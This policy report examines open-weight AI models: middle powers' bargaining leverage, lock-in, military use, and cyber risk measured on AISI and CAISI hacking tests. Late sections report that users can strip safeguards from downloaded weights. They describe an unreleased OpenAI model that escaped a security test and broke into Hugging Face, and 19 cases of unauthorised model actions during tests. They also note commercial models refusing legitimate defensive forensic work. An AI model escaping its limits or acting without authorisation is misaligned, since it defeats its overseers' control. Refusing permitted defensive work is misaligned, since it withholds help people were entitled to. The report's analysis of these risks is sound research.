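Switching costs can cancel much of the benefit of having an open model as a fallback. Suppose a supplier's model is worth 100 to a country and the open model is worth 80. If switching costs 30, the fallback is worth only 50, and the supplier can demand 50. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) describes two ways in which countries can become locked in even with open models. In vertical lock-in, a country that adopts a model also takes the cloud service and chips that come with it. Huawei, for example, has marketed DeepSeek as part of its cloud service in South Africa. In horizontal lock-in, the applications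 that a country builds come to depend on one family of models.

A Lawfare article compares Chinese open weights with the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese companies once supplied abroad. Ethiopia, one of the buyers, needed years and a second Chinese supplier to recover some of its bargaining power. The comparison only partly fits, because a ministry can copy weights to another company's servers in a day but cannot move a phone network. It fits better if the Chinese company that supplies the model also runs the data centre.

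A good fallback, such as an open model, limits what a supplier can extract from a country, but it does not make the supplier need anything in return. Losing one small ministry as a customer would hardly affect an American company. To win concessions, a government must be able to offer large contracts or something else that Americans want.

### How fast a download loses value

Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on the ECI in July 2026, 5.2 points below the 162.5 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored the month before. Epoch AI's margins of error for the two scores overlap slightly, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year and a user keeps the same copy of K3, the gap grows to 19.2 points after one year and 33.2 after two.

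The ECI measures capability, not value, so the next table uses invented rates to convert ECI points into value. Access to a frontier model is always worth 100. A tax office that uses a model to sort letters loses 0.5 for each point its model is behind the frontier, while a software company whose competitors use the best models loses 4 per point.

| Value of the downloaded copy | July 2026 | One year later | Two years later |
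|---|---|---|---|
| Tax office | 97 | 90 | 83 |
| Software company | 79 | 23 | 0 |

For the software company, a good fallback becomes a poor one within a year. The tax office's copy still sorts letters as well as before, so the office loses only what a better model could have added. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a workshop held with the Carnegie Endowment in June 2026, suggests that many national plans may depend on this distinction. Governments often have not worked out which uses need frontier models and which need only "good enough" AI.

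The company can avoid the decline by downloading each new open model. If the gap stayed at eight points, the average that Epoch AI measured in early 2026, its fallback would be worth 68 every year. Most of its bargaining power therefore comes from the expectation that somebody will keep publishing good open-weight models.

The open-weight models that other countries could fall back on currently come mainly from Chinese companies. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to release basic models freely, review frontier models before release and keep the most sensitive ones at home. If it does, the open models available to foreign users would fall further behind the frontier, and American suppliers could demand more from those users. Beijing could also ask for something in return for continued releases.

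Open models became a valuable fallback only fairly recently. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. The claim about R1 is exaggerated, since developers used its output to train other models. But a buyer in early 2025 could hardly have threatened to replace its programmers' AI tools with R1.

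### Has the threat worked?

Other developers quickly advertised alternatives when Washington restricted the Anthropic models. According to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model that any company could run anywhere. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen a day later, and Japan's Sakana advertised Fugu Ultra as free from the risk of export controls. Lawfare considers all three announcements responses to the order. That may be true of the advertising, but Z.ai cannot have trained GLM-5.2 in a day. There is also no public evidence that these alternatives influenced Washington's decision to lift the order.

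American advisers' recommendations are better evidence that the competition matters. In April 2026, CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* urged the Commerce Department to include open-weight models in the packages it promotes abroad, because closed models could lose to cheaper and more flexible Chinese ones. It also proposed subsidising confidential computing, which hides a customer's data even from the cloud company. CNAS would have less reason to suggest such concessions if foreign governments had no alternative. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* had earlier warned that Biden's chip rule could push restricted countries towards open models as an "escape hatch".

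These are recommendations, and it is hard to find a government that has won a lower price or a firmer contract by threatening to switch to an open model. The Stanford memo's questions for future research include which kinds of leverage have actually secured good terms.

### What American companies need from other countries

Some countries can also put pressure on American suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korea is a leading producer of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Brookings also points to optics, wafers and other chipmaking materials from Europe and Japan.

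These threats would take effect at different speeds. If South Korea stopped exporting memory, makers of AI chips would run short once their stocks ran out. If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, chip factories could keep using the ones they have, at least until they needed spare parts. By contrast, a supplier can switch off an AI model within hours. Dutch or Korean companies would also lose their best customers under an export ban.

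Brookings expects that Washington might retaliate by attaching conditions to GPU licences, tightening cloud contracts or using its security relationships. US export rules already cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology. Brookings therefore advises against using supply chains as a threat and hopes that mutual dependence will make both sides more careful. The advice is sensible for Japan and South Korea, which rely on American military protection.

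The Stanford memo warns that a country may be able to use its leverage only once before its customers find other suppliers. For example, after Japan tightened export controls in 2019 on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, the South Korean government funded domestic production and the chipmakers began to buy elsewhere.

Chatham House thinks energy may give middle powers the most leverage, because electricity could be the main limit on AI by 2030. It credits the United Arab Emirates' cheap power, abundant capital and useful location with securing the first foreign site of OpenAI's Stargate data centre project. Abu Dhabi's money and electricity seem to have mattered much more than its Falcon models. A host country also gains some leverage once a data centre is built, because the owner cannot move it. But the chips inside become outdated within a few years, and the US government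 can refuse to license new ones.

Countries with large markets can set conditions for companies that sell there, which is partly why Schwab and colleagues count them as middle powers. The European Union has used such conditions to change the behaviour of American technology companies. Small countries have much less to offer, and according to the Stanford memo, states without something like India's data or Brazil's energy probably have little leverage.

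Open models can help a country use this leverage, though they do not create it. Suppose the Netherlands delayed exports of lithography machines and Washington responded by cutting off frontier models. Using the invented numbers from the health ministry example, Dutch users would lose 20 a year with the good fallback instead of 80, so they could hold out four times as long for the same total loss.

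### Adopt the best models or build on open ones

The Tony Blair Institute advises governments not to build national models from scratch, because such models soon fall behind. It expects most of the value of AI to come from adapting and using models, and wants governments to pay for datasets, tests, shared software and staff who can work with any model. It thinks this would also give countries influence over how AI develops. Larry Ellison, one of the institute's major donors, founded Oracle, which sells cloud computing to governments.

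AI Singapore's experience supports the practical part of this advice. The programme has changed base models several times, and Google, Alibaba and Nvidia have all helped it. Its experience gives less support to the claim about influence. AI Singapore made some of these companies' models better at Tamil and Thai, but it could not stop any of them from keeping their next model closed.

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) also recommends adoption, but of frontier AI. Leicht has separately criticised the pursuit of sovereignty as a reflex that leaves countries on a "permanent periphery". Ball has advised the White House on AI policy, and American companies would gain customers if governments followed the paper's advice. The advice is still good for a country that gets much more value from the best model than from the second best. But as its companies build more tools around one supplier,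 frontier access becomes more valuable and switching becomes more expensive, so the supplier can demand more. The country could limit this by regularly testing an open model on the same work.

### Pool money and contracts

Brookings wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to share the parts of AI development that need scale, such as large training runs, while each country keeps control of its own applications. The collaboration would start with AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and other systems where buyers may refuse Chinese technology at any price. Starting there would avoid competing with free general-purpose models.

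Money is the main difficulty. Brookings estimates that a credible effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while European and national programmes can provide tens of billions. Its more practical proposal is to use contracts, because companies could borrow against guaranteed orders, as Airbus did when it was new. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, and 1% of that is €20 billion, twice the public funding for the EU's planned AI gigafactories.

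Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards without producing a competitor to the American companies. Airbus had a company responsible for delivery and airlines that had promised to buy its planes. The AI project Brookings proposes, which would build on the Japanese project Noetra, does not have either yet. Noetra does not expect its robotics model until around fiscal year 2030.

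The Stanford memo discusses a broader version of this idea, a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware that would be an alternative to the American and Chinese systems. It would work only if countries agreed on standards and bought jointly, and the memo predicts that Washington would offer countries separate deals.

Another invented example shows why such deals could work. Five countries share a system that costs 100 and is worth 30 to each, so each pays 20 and gains 10. Washington then offers one member a deal worth 15 if it leaves. The other four now pay 25 each and gain only 5. If a second member leaves, the remaining three would each have to pay about 33 for something worth 30, and the project collapses. Brookings proposes to prevent this by making purchase commitments binding and giving access only to countries that keep contributing. Those rules would give members more reason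 to stay, but governments would have to agree to them before seeing a working product.

### Align with Washington or deal with everyone

CNAS, which writes mainly for American policymakers, thinks it is unrealistic for other countries to adopt American technology at every level. It wants the United States to become their "sovereign partner of choice".

Partners would decide how to use the systems, but as CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) points out, the underlying chips, frontier models and cloud services would mostly stay under American control.

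Aligning with one power is fast and gives a country better technology than it could build itself. Chatham House, which lists this as one of four options, warns that a junior partner has few alternatives if its patron's priorities change. The June 2026 order showed that Washington would restrict foreigners' access to a model without exempting its allies. According to the Stanford memo, many countries do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner, so its promises are less reassuring than mutual dependence. An agreement that guaranteed access in exchange for security commitments would help, but a later president could abandon it.

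Chatham House's other options are to specialise in one part of the supply chain, share resources with other countries, or hedge by using several suppliers. It says open models make hedging easier because a government can adapt several of them without depending on one company. But hedging needs skilled staff and can make the United States and China suspicious, so Chatham House recommends it for countries such as Singapore and Japan. It cites Britain, which let Google buy the AI company DeepMind in 2014, as a warning to countries that specialise.

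*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that South Korea, Singapore and India can gain influence by acting as intermediaries. The United States and China cannot easily verify each other's claims about AI, so a third country that both trust could test and certify systems. This role may help such countries shape international standards, but it has not secured them access. Singapore had no direct access to Claude Mythos in May 2026, and its companies have needed American licences for advanced chips since November.

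### What armed forces do with their own models

Armed forces have stronger reasons than most users to run models on their own machines. They handle secrets, and a ship or a drone may have no reliable connection to a data centre. Chatham House reports that even American allies worry about the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets US authorities demand data that American companies store abroad.

A supplier can also object to how a military uses its products. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after press reports that the military had used the company's servers for mass surveillance of Palestinians.

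Maintenance is another reason. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, which concerns the US military, argues that several companies can compete to update an open model, while only the developer can change a closed one. The US Army once rejected an aircraft bid that was $3.6 billion cheaper than the winning one, partly because it wanted full access to the technical data needed for maintenance. CSIS also expects open alternatives to improve the Pentagon's bargaining position with developers of closed models.

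Outside the two leading powers, armed forces have taken different approaches:

| Country | What it uses | What is known about the effect |
|---|---|---|
| France | The armed forces ministry has a framework agreement with Mistral to run its models on French-controlled machines | No published results |
| Ukraine | AI in drones, fire control and battlefield awareness; a national language model based on Google's Gemma | The government says AI-enabled systems save lives every day, but gives no figures |
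| Israel | According to press reports from 2025, an intelligence unit trained a language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations | No public test of its accuracy |
| South Korea | SK Telecom has supplied its A.X K1 model for defence applications | No published results |

France benefits mainly from having a domestic developer. It could use downloaded weights without Mistral, but Mistral can also adapt its models to secret data and is subject to French law. Israel's intelligence unit needed a model that understood spoken Palestinian Arabic, and the unit could not realistically send its intercepts to a foreign company.

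Ukraine's records of real combat may give it more leverage than its open language model does, since few allies have anything similar. Oleksandr Bornyakov, the acting digital minister, wrote in a foreword for the Tony Blair Institute that Ukraine chose Gemma because sovereignty means "owning the adaptation layer", but he mentions the model in connection with public services. A drone that recognises a tank typically uses a much smaller vision system.

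Even the US military had little evidence in 2024 about the effects of using open models. CSIS recommended that the Pentagon start collecting data on where its systems used them and how that affected costs. The public evidence therefore shows why armed forces want open models, but not whether they fight better with them.

Keeping all data and computing at home also creates a target. Iranian strikes on the Emirates disabled two of Amazon's three data centres in the region and disrupted banks and payments. CNAS notes that Emirati rules on keeping data in the country had limited the use of backups abroad. A defence ministry can cheaply store copies of a model's weights in several places, but spare GPUs to run them are expensive.

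### If a small lead becomes decisive

So far, a slightly weaker model has been worth only slightly less. That may not hold if the best models speed up AI research itself or give one state an overwhelming military or cyber advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes a "decisive strategic advantage" as the ability to get one's way across all forms of power and to keep that position indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that, during very rapid progress, a lead of months could mean having far superhuman AI while rivals have roughly human-level AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that such an advantage could replace a world of independent states with a hierarchy under one of them, and that states racing for it could lose control of AI altogether.

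In that case, a near-frontier model would be a poor fallback. Clancy and Naugle compare generations of AI with generations of fighter aircraft, where a few modern jets can defeat a larger fleet of old ones. The comparison fits direct competition, such as attacking and defending a network, but not a hospital that uses AI to write letters, because the letters don't get worse when someone else has a better model.

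The usual measure of lag would give only a weak warning of such a change. Suppose open models are eight ECI points behind and both sides gain 14 points a year, which is a lag of about seven months. The leading laboratory's models then double its pace to 28 points, while open models continue at 14. After a year the gap has grown to

8 + 28 − 14 = 22 points

but the lag is only 9.4 months, because the leader raced through the open models' new score soon after it accelerated.

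There is some evidence for this view. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the best open model was six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, compared with its earlier estimate of four months for general capability. In April that year, Anthropic gave only about 50 organisations access to its strongest cyber model. Cheung and Wang report that leading Chinese founders believe a shortage of computing power has left China roughly two years behind the United States. If so, Chinese developers would find it harder to keep up with a sudden acceleration.

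On the other hand, open models have repeatedly caught up with earlier frontier models, and a laboratory that designs a better weapon still has to test and build it. *Demonstrating Restraint* predicts that foreign governments will be very worried by the prospect of such an advantage, so they may act before anyone has it. Countries that supply chipmaking equipment or memory would also have the most leverage before then, while the leader still needs more chips. If they take this possibility seriously, they should negotiate access to frontier models now instead of relying on the next open release.

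Different developments would support each position:

| Development | What it would support | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open models stay close to the frontier and new ones keep coming out | The Tony Blair Institute's advice to build on open models | Mostly yes so far, but Beijing could restrict releases |
| Governments sign binding orders for a shared system and reject separate American deals | Brookings' plan and the third stack | The EU has only proposed new purchasing criteria |
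| Washington guarantees access and keeps its word during a dispute | CNAS's partnership and alignment | Fable 5 returned after 19 days, without a guarantee for the future |
| A country trades chips, materials or energy for reliable access to frontier models | Specialisation, as described by Chatham House | The Emirates secured data centres and some chips, but Washington still licenses large sales |
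| Unreleased models pull far ahead, or defenders with open models cannot stop attackers with better ones | The decisive-advantage argument | The cyber lag is longer than the general one, but no state has a decisive lead |

Outsiders would probably notice the last of these developments late, because laboratories do not have to publish scores for models they keep to themselves.

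## Whether open models spread risk along with capability

An Indonesian bank can download open weights in case its access to other models is cut off, but the same weights are available to people who want to break into its systems. As models spread, risk can grow because more people can use a capable model without supervision and more organisations can train one.

Unsupervised use and the number of developers don't always increase together. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro let many people use a model without supervision but added no new developer. Malaysia's YTL became a developer when it launched ILMU, but it kept the model on its own servers, where it can monitor how customers use it. Having more developers also creates more places where someone could steal a model, skip the safety tests or lose control of an experiment.

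### Why safeguards are weaker once weights are public

Publishing a model's weights ends the developer's control over how people use it. The developer can train the model beforehand to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily, according to the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

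Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), found that GLM-5.2 might be harder to trick with prompts than other Chinese open models. But it noted that this does not stop users who run the model on their own machines from getting around its safeguards.

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous skills. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the text and reinforcement learning tasks it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The model was still very good at hacking, probably because breaking into software takes many of the same skills as writing it.

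Few individuals can run a model as large as Kimi K3 unsupervised. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, which is as large as K3.1 Pro. At $2 per chip-hour, 64 chips would cost $128 an hour. Most people would have to use a hosting company, which can choose to monitor them. Smaller models are much easier to run privately.

### How far open models trail in hacking tests

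For its July 2026 estimate, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen were suitable for a technically minded beginner and eight required an expert with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older.

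AISI also tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model must break into step by step without help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

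The lag depends on the kind of task. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi 2.5. On structured security tasks, the model was competitive with American models about two months older, but it was worse at finding and exploiting new flaws.

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 when the two institutes tested it together that July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. In ExploitBench, a model gets 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and must try to turn each into a working attack. The table adds AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), with details from Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

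| Test | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average steps of 32 | GLM-5.2: 11; Kimi K3: 17 | Best American models: 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 | Best two: 6 and 7 of 10 |
| ExploitBench, overall score | GLM-5.2: 24%; Kimi K3: 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench, attacker can run any code | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | Best models: 20 of 41 on average |
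| Doing Life, a small company network | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 3 of 10 | Claude Mythos 5: 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life, harder version | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 1 success | Claude Mythos 5: none |
| Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range | Kimi K3.1 Pro: none | Mythos 5: none; GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded |

In July, the two institutes could still point to an outcome that Kimi K3 never reached. If the 41 flaws were a random sample, zero successes would mean with 95% confidence that its true success rate was below about

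3 / 41 ≈ 7%

Kimi K3.1 Pro then matched Mythos 5 on the new ranges in December. The difference between them, three successes against two in ten attempts, is too small to rank them. Mythos 5 dates from June and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in early November, so the gap was about five months. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while openly available hacking capability has risen. Moonshot can still say that it did not extend the frontier, because two OpenAI models had completed a range that K3.1 Pro could not.

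None of these networks had people defending them, and The Last Ones did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. The results therefore apply more to small, neglected networks than to a well-defended bank. In the joint tests, evaluators also switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure what the models could do, so an ordinary customer would find these models less helpful for an attack. They did not need to do this for Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, whose safeguards did not stop them from attempting the tasks.

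CAISI has a stake in the comparison, because its parent agency describes it as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI. It found DeepSeek well behind American models in September 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking still behind them that November. But AISI took part in the Kimi K3 tests, and it reported the results for K3.1 Pro, which were less favorable to American companies.

Price may matter to attackers as much as a model's skill. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so someone could make 71 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus. That helps an attacker who can try 71 different companies and needs only one of them to be vulnerable. Repeating an attack on the same target doesn't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step, and the DeepSeek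 model got less far than an American model from seven months earlier.

### What attackers did in autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using free software, originally written for people who test their own defences, that lets a model plan and carry out an intrusion. They combined it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The most common of these programs, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission, and the FBI says both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

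This is direct evidence that open models help attackers, but the NCSC gave no breakdown between open models and access bought from illegal resellers. Those resellers sell access to models that companies run on their own servers, so some of the same attacks would have happened without any published weights. Better customer checks would stop some of the attacks made through resellers but would have no effect on a downloaded model.

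The NCSC also found nothing new in the attacks themselves. Attackers used known weaknesses and tools already available to a typical attacker, but worked faster, more persistently and at lower cost. Martin quotes its judgement that "nearly everything the NCSC has seen can be prevented" by good security practice. The software was also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though later versions may be quieter.

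That is reassuring for an organisation with a competent security team. A small clinic that was years behind on its updates used to be fairly safe because nobody had time to attack it, and cheap AI removes that protection. On 3 November, officials had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly discovered flaws, so the increase described three weeks later may be in its early stages.

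### When withholding a model helps

If publishing a model helps attackers, withholding it should delay them. Commey works out which attackers it delays, and whether it delays defenders more than attackers.

The model has three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, can steal weights, distil a hosted model or find a foreign equivalent. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many organisations and volunteer programmers who have to protect their own software. The developer can keep its AI model on its servers, give selected defenders early access before publishing it, publish it with safeguards, or publish it with hardly any.

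Commey assumes that if the developer withholds the model, each group has a constant chance of finding an adequate substitute, at a rate of λ per year and independently of the others. The average wait is 1/λ years. Compared with withholding, immediate publication then adds this much to a group's expected capability after t years:

added capability = q e<sup>−λt</sup>

Here q is how useful the model is to the group. The paper's illustrative rates are 0.95 per year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which correspond to average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After one year, publication adds 0.39q for attackers and 0.50q for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, defenders lose more than attackers when it is withheld.

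But opportunistic attackers have almost no other way to get such a model. Their λ is close to zero, so publication adds almost the full q. Withholding a model can therefore stop many petty criminals even if it doesn't stop spies.

Commey ranks the four choices by adding up their benefits and harms over time and subtracting a one-off penalty for releasing weights, which cannot be recalled. With the illustrative values, giving defenders a head start ranks first, slightly ahead of publishing with safeguards. Keeping the model closed is best when opportunistic misuse would be severe and sophisticated attackers are slow to find a substitute. If a hostile state already has an equivalent, withholding the model mainly takes a tool away from defenders, and is worthwhile only if the misuse and worst-case losses it prevents outweigh the defenders' loss.

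A head start works only if defenders finish protecting their systems before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes. The chance of that is

μ / (μ + λ) × ( 1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ)T</sup> )

where μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the sophisticated attackers' rate and T is the length of the head start in years. Suppose defenders take five months on average, attackers take six, and the head start lasts half a year. With μ = 2.5 and λ = 2, the chance is about 50%. An unlimited head start would raise it only to 56%, because attackers often find a substitute first.

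The ranking changes easily with the assumptions behind it. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, and publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start in 31.3%, keeping the model closed in 18.3% and publishing with few restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities, because Commey chose the ranges for the inputs rather than measuring them. With wider ranges, keeping the model closed was best in 32.3% of cases, almost as often as publishing with safeguards. The results also depend on a fixed assumption that open release brings larger everyday benefits, such as privacy and competition.

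The assumption of independence may be a bigger problem. The most likely substitute for a closed American model is the next Chinese open one, which attackers and defenders can download on the same day. Withholding the American model then delays both groups by about the same amount, and the outcome depends on which group uses the new model first. In a variant where both groups get the weights together but need time to use them, Commey finds that immediate publication with safeguards is better than a head start only if defenders are faster. The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, which favours giving defenders a head start.

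### Defence and outside scrutiny

Hugging Face needed an open model in July 2026 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by an AI agent that had broken into part of its systems. Commey recounts that commercial models refused the task because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence away from outside companies.

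The intruder was mainly a closed model, an unreleased OpenAI system that had escaped the limits of an internal security test, and an open model helped with the defence. Hugging Face benefits when people use open models, and nobody has measured how often closed models refuse defensive work. A company could also solve the problem of refusals by giving known emergency teams special access, though a foreign team might have to wait for the company's approval.

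Published weights also let outsiders study a model's internal workings, as AISI does in some of its safety research. Academics can repeat each other's tests on the same model, which is impossible once a company has changed or withdrawn a hosted one. Moonshot adds that open models help more organisations check old, neglected software for flaws. That is plausible, but somebody must still write a patch for each flaw, and the software's owners must install it.

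### Safety tests by newer developers

Some of the newer developers publish safety tests, but practice is uneven. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable and how they would test for them. The signatories included G42 and TII from the Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and France's Mistral. Naver and G42 published frameworks by the February 2025 deadline, but Mistral and TII did not. No Indian developer signed, and neither did MBZUAI, the Emirati university behind K2-Horizon.

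Technical reports, such as the one on the university's earlier K2 Think, more often include tests of whether the finished assistant refuses harmful requests. These tests are useful to a bank that wants to put a chatbot on its website, but they are less informative about the risk of publishing a model's weights, because users can then change how the model responds. A more useful test measures what the model could do after someone deliberately retrained it for harm. OpenAI ran this kind of test before it released its open models in 2025.

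The government tests described above cover only American and Chinese models, so there is no comparable measurement for South Korea's Motif 3 or for K2-Horizon. Both scored lower on the general index than GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, so they probably added little to what attackers could do. This would change if a newer developer published the best open model in a dangerous field such as virology, and the model's strength in that field might not be apparent from its general score.

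Training more models also creates risks before release. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had not been published or stolen. Schwab and colleagues mention 19 cases in which models took unauthorised actions against real systems or people during AISI's tests. If experienced testers can lose control of a model in this way, a new developer with a small security team can too.

### Laws in twenty jurisdictions

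The August 2026 survey by Schwab and colleagues examined four kinds of provisions for general-purpose AI in twenty middle-power jurisdictions: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions have at least three of the four kinds, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. The rest are in guidance, strategies and proposals.

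Outside the European Union, no jurisdiction in the survey legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Bans cover uses of a system nearly four times as often as they cover its capabilities. A government can punish a person who uses a model to steal from a bank, for example, but it usually has no power to stop a developer from publishing a model that makes the theft easy. Almost none of the public bodies that evaluate AI have the power to act on their findings.

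Even the EU's rules would miss many of the models in this report. They presume that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses a systemic risk, which means its developer must test it. The largest K2-Horizon runs used less than half that many, and SK Telecom's A.X K2 used about a sixth. The European Commission can also apply the duty to smaller models, but only by designating them individually. Mistral is more likely to face this duty because it is based in the EU and some of its models are much larger.

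Compute thresholds spare small developers the cost of extensive testing. They work poorly for a model that learned from a stronger one, because training compute does not measure how much the model gained from the stronger one.

### Whether more developers make agreement harder

An international agreement might forbid publishing models above a certain level of hacking skill. Suppose each developer able to break it has a 95% chance of complying, independently of the others. With three such developers, the chance that all comply is

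0.95<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.86

and with ten it falls to 0.60. A single breach is enough, because nobody can recall the weights. Real developers influence one another, so the numbers are only illustrative, but each additional developer makes such an agreement more fragile.

Most newer developers could not yet break an agreement about the frontier, because their models are well behind it. They also need American chips, so Washington could press them to comply. But the number of capable developers is likely to grow. Developers also keep getting more capability from the same compute, as K2-Horizon showed, so a compute limit would have to fall over time to keep restricting the same capability.

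Chatham House gives other reasons why global coordination is difficult. According to Schwab and colleagues' summary of its argument, private companies hold the data about what models can do, great-power rivalry rules out binding commitments, and international institutions cannot enforce them. Chatham House expects real progress only after a cross-border AI crisis. All three obstacles would remain even if only American and Chinese companies trained large models.

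Some writers think other countries can make agreement easier. Tran, for example, proposes that they check American and Chinese claims. Schwab and colleagues argue that middle powers can close gaps in their own laws before the world agrees on which capabilities to prohibit, and can build the testing and reporting systems a treaty would need. Countries that have trained their own large models would have more of the engineers needed for this work. Leicht doubts that middle powers' rules can restrain frontier developers at all, and would have those countries concentrate on how people use AI within their own borders.

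Europe's influence depends partly on whether its rules change the models themselves. A developer can sell the same model everywhere and provide extra paperwork only in Europe, and then users elsewhere gain little. But if European rules require changes to a model's training, making a separate version for each market would be expensive, so the safer version might become the standard. An open-weight developer would have to make those changes before releasing the model.
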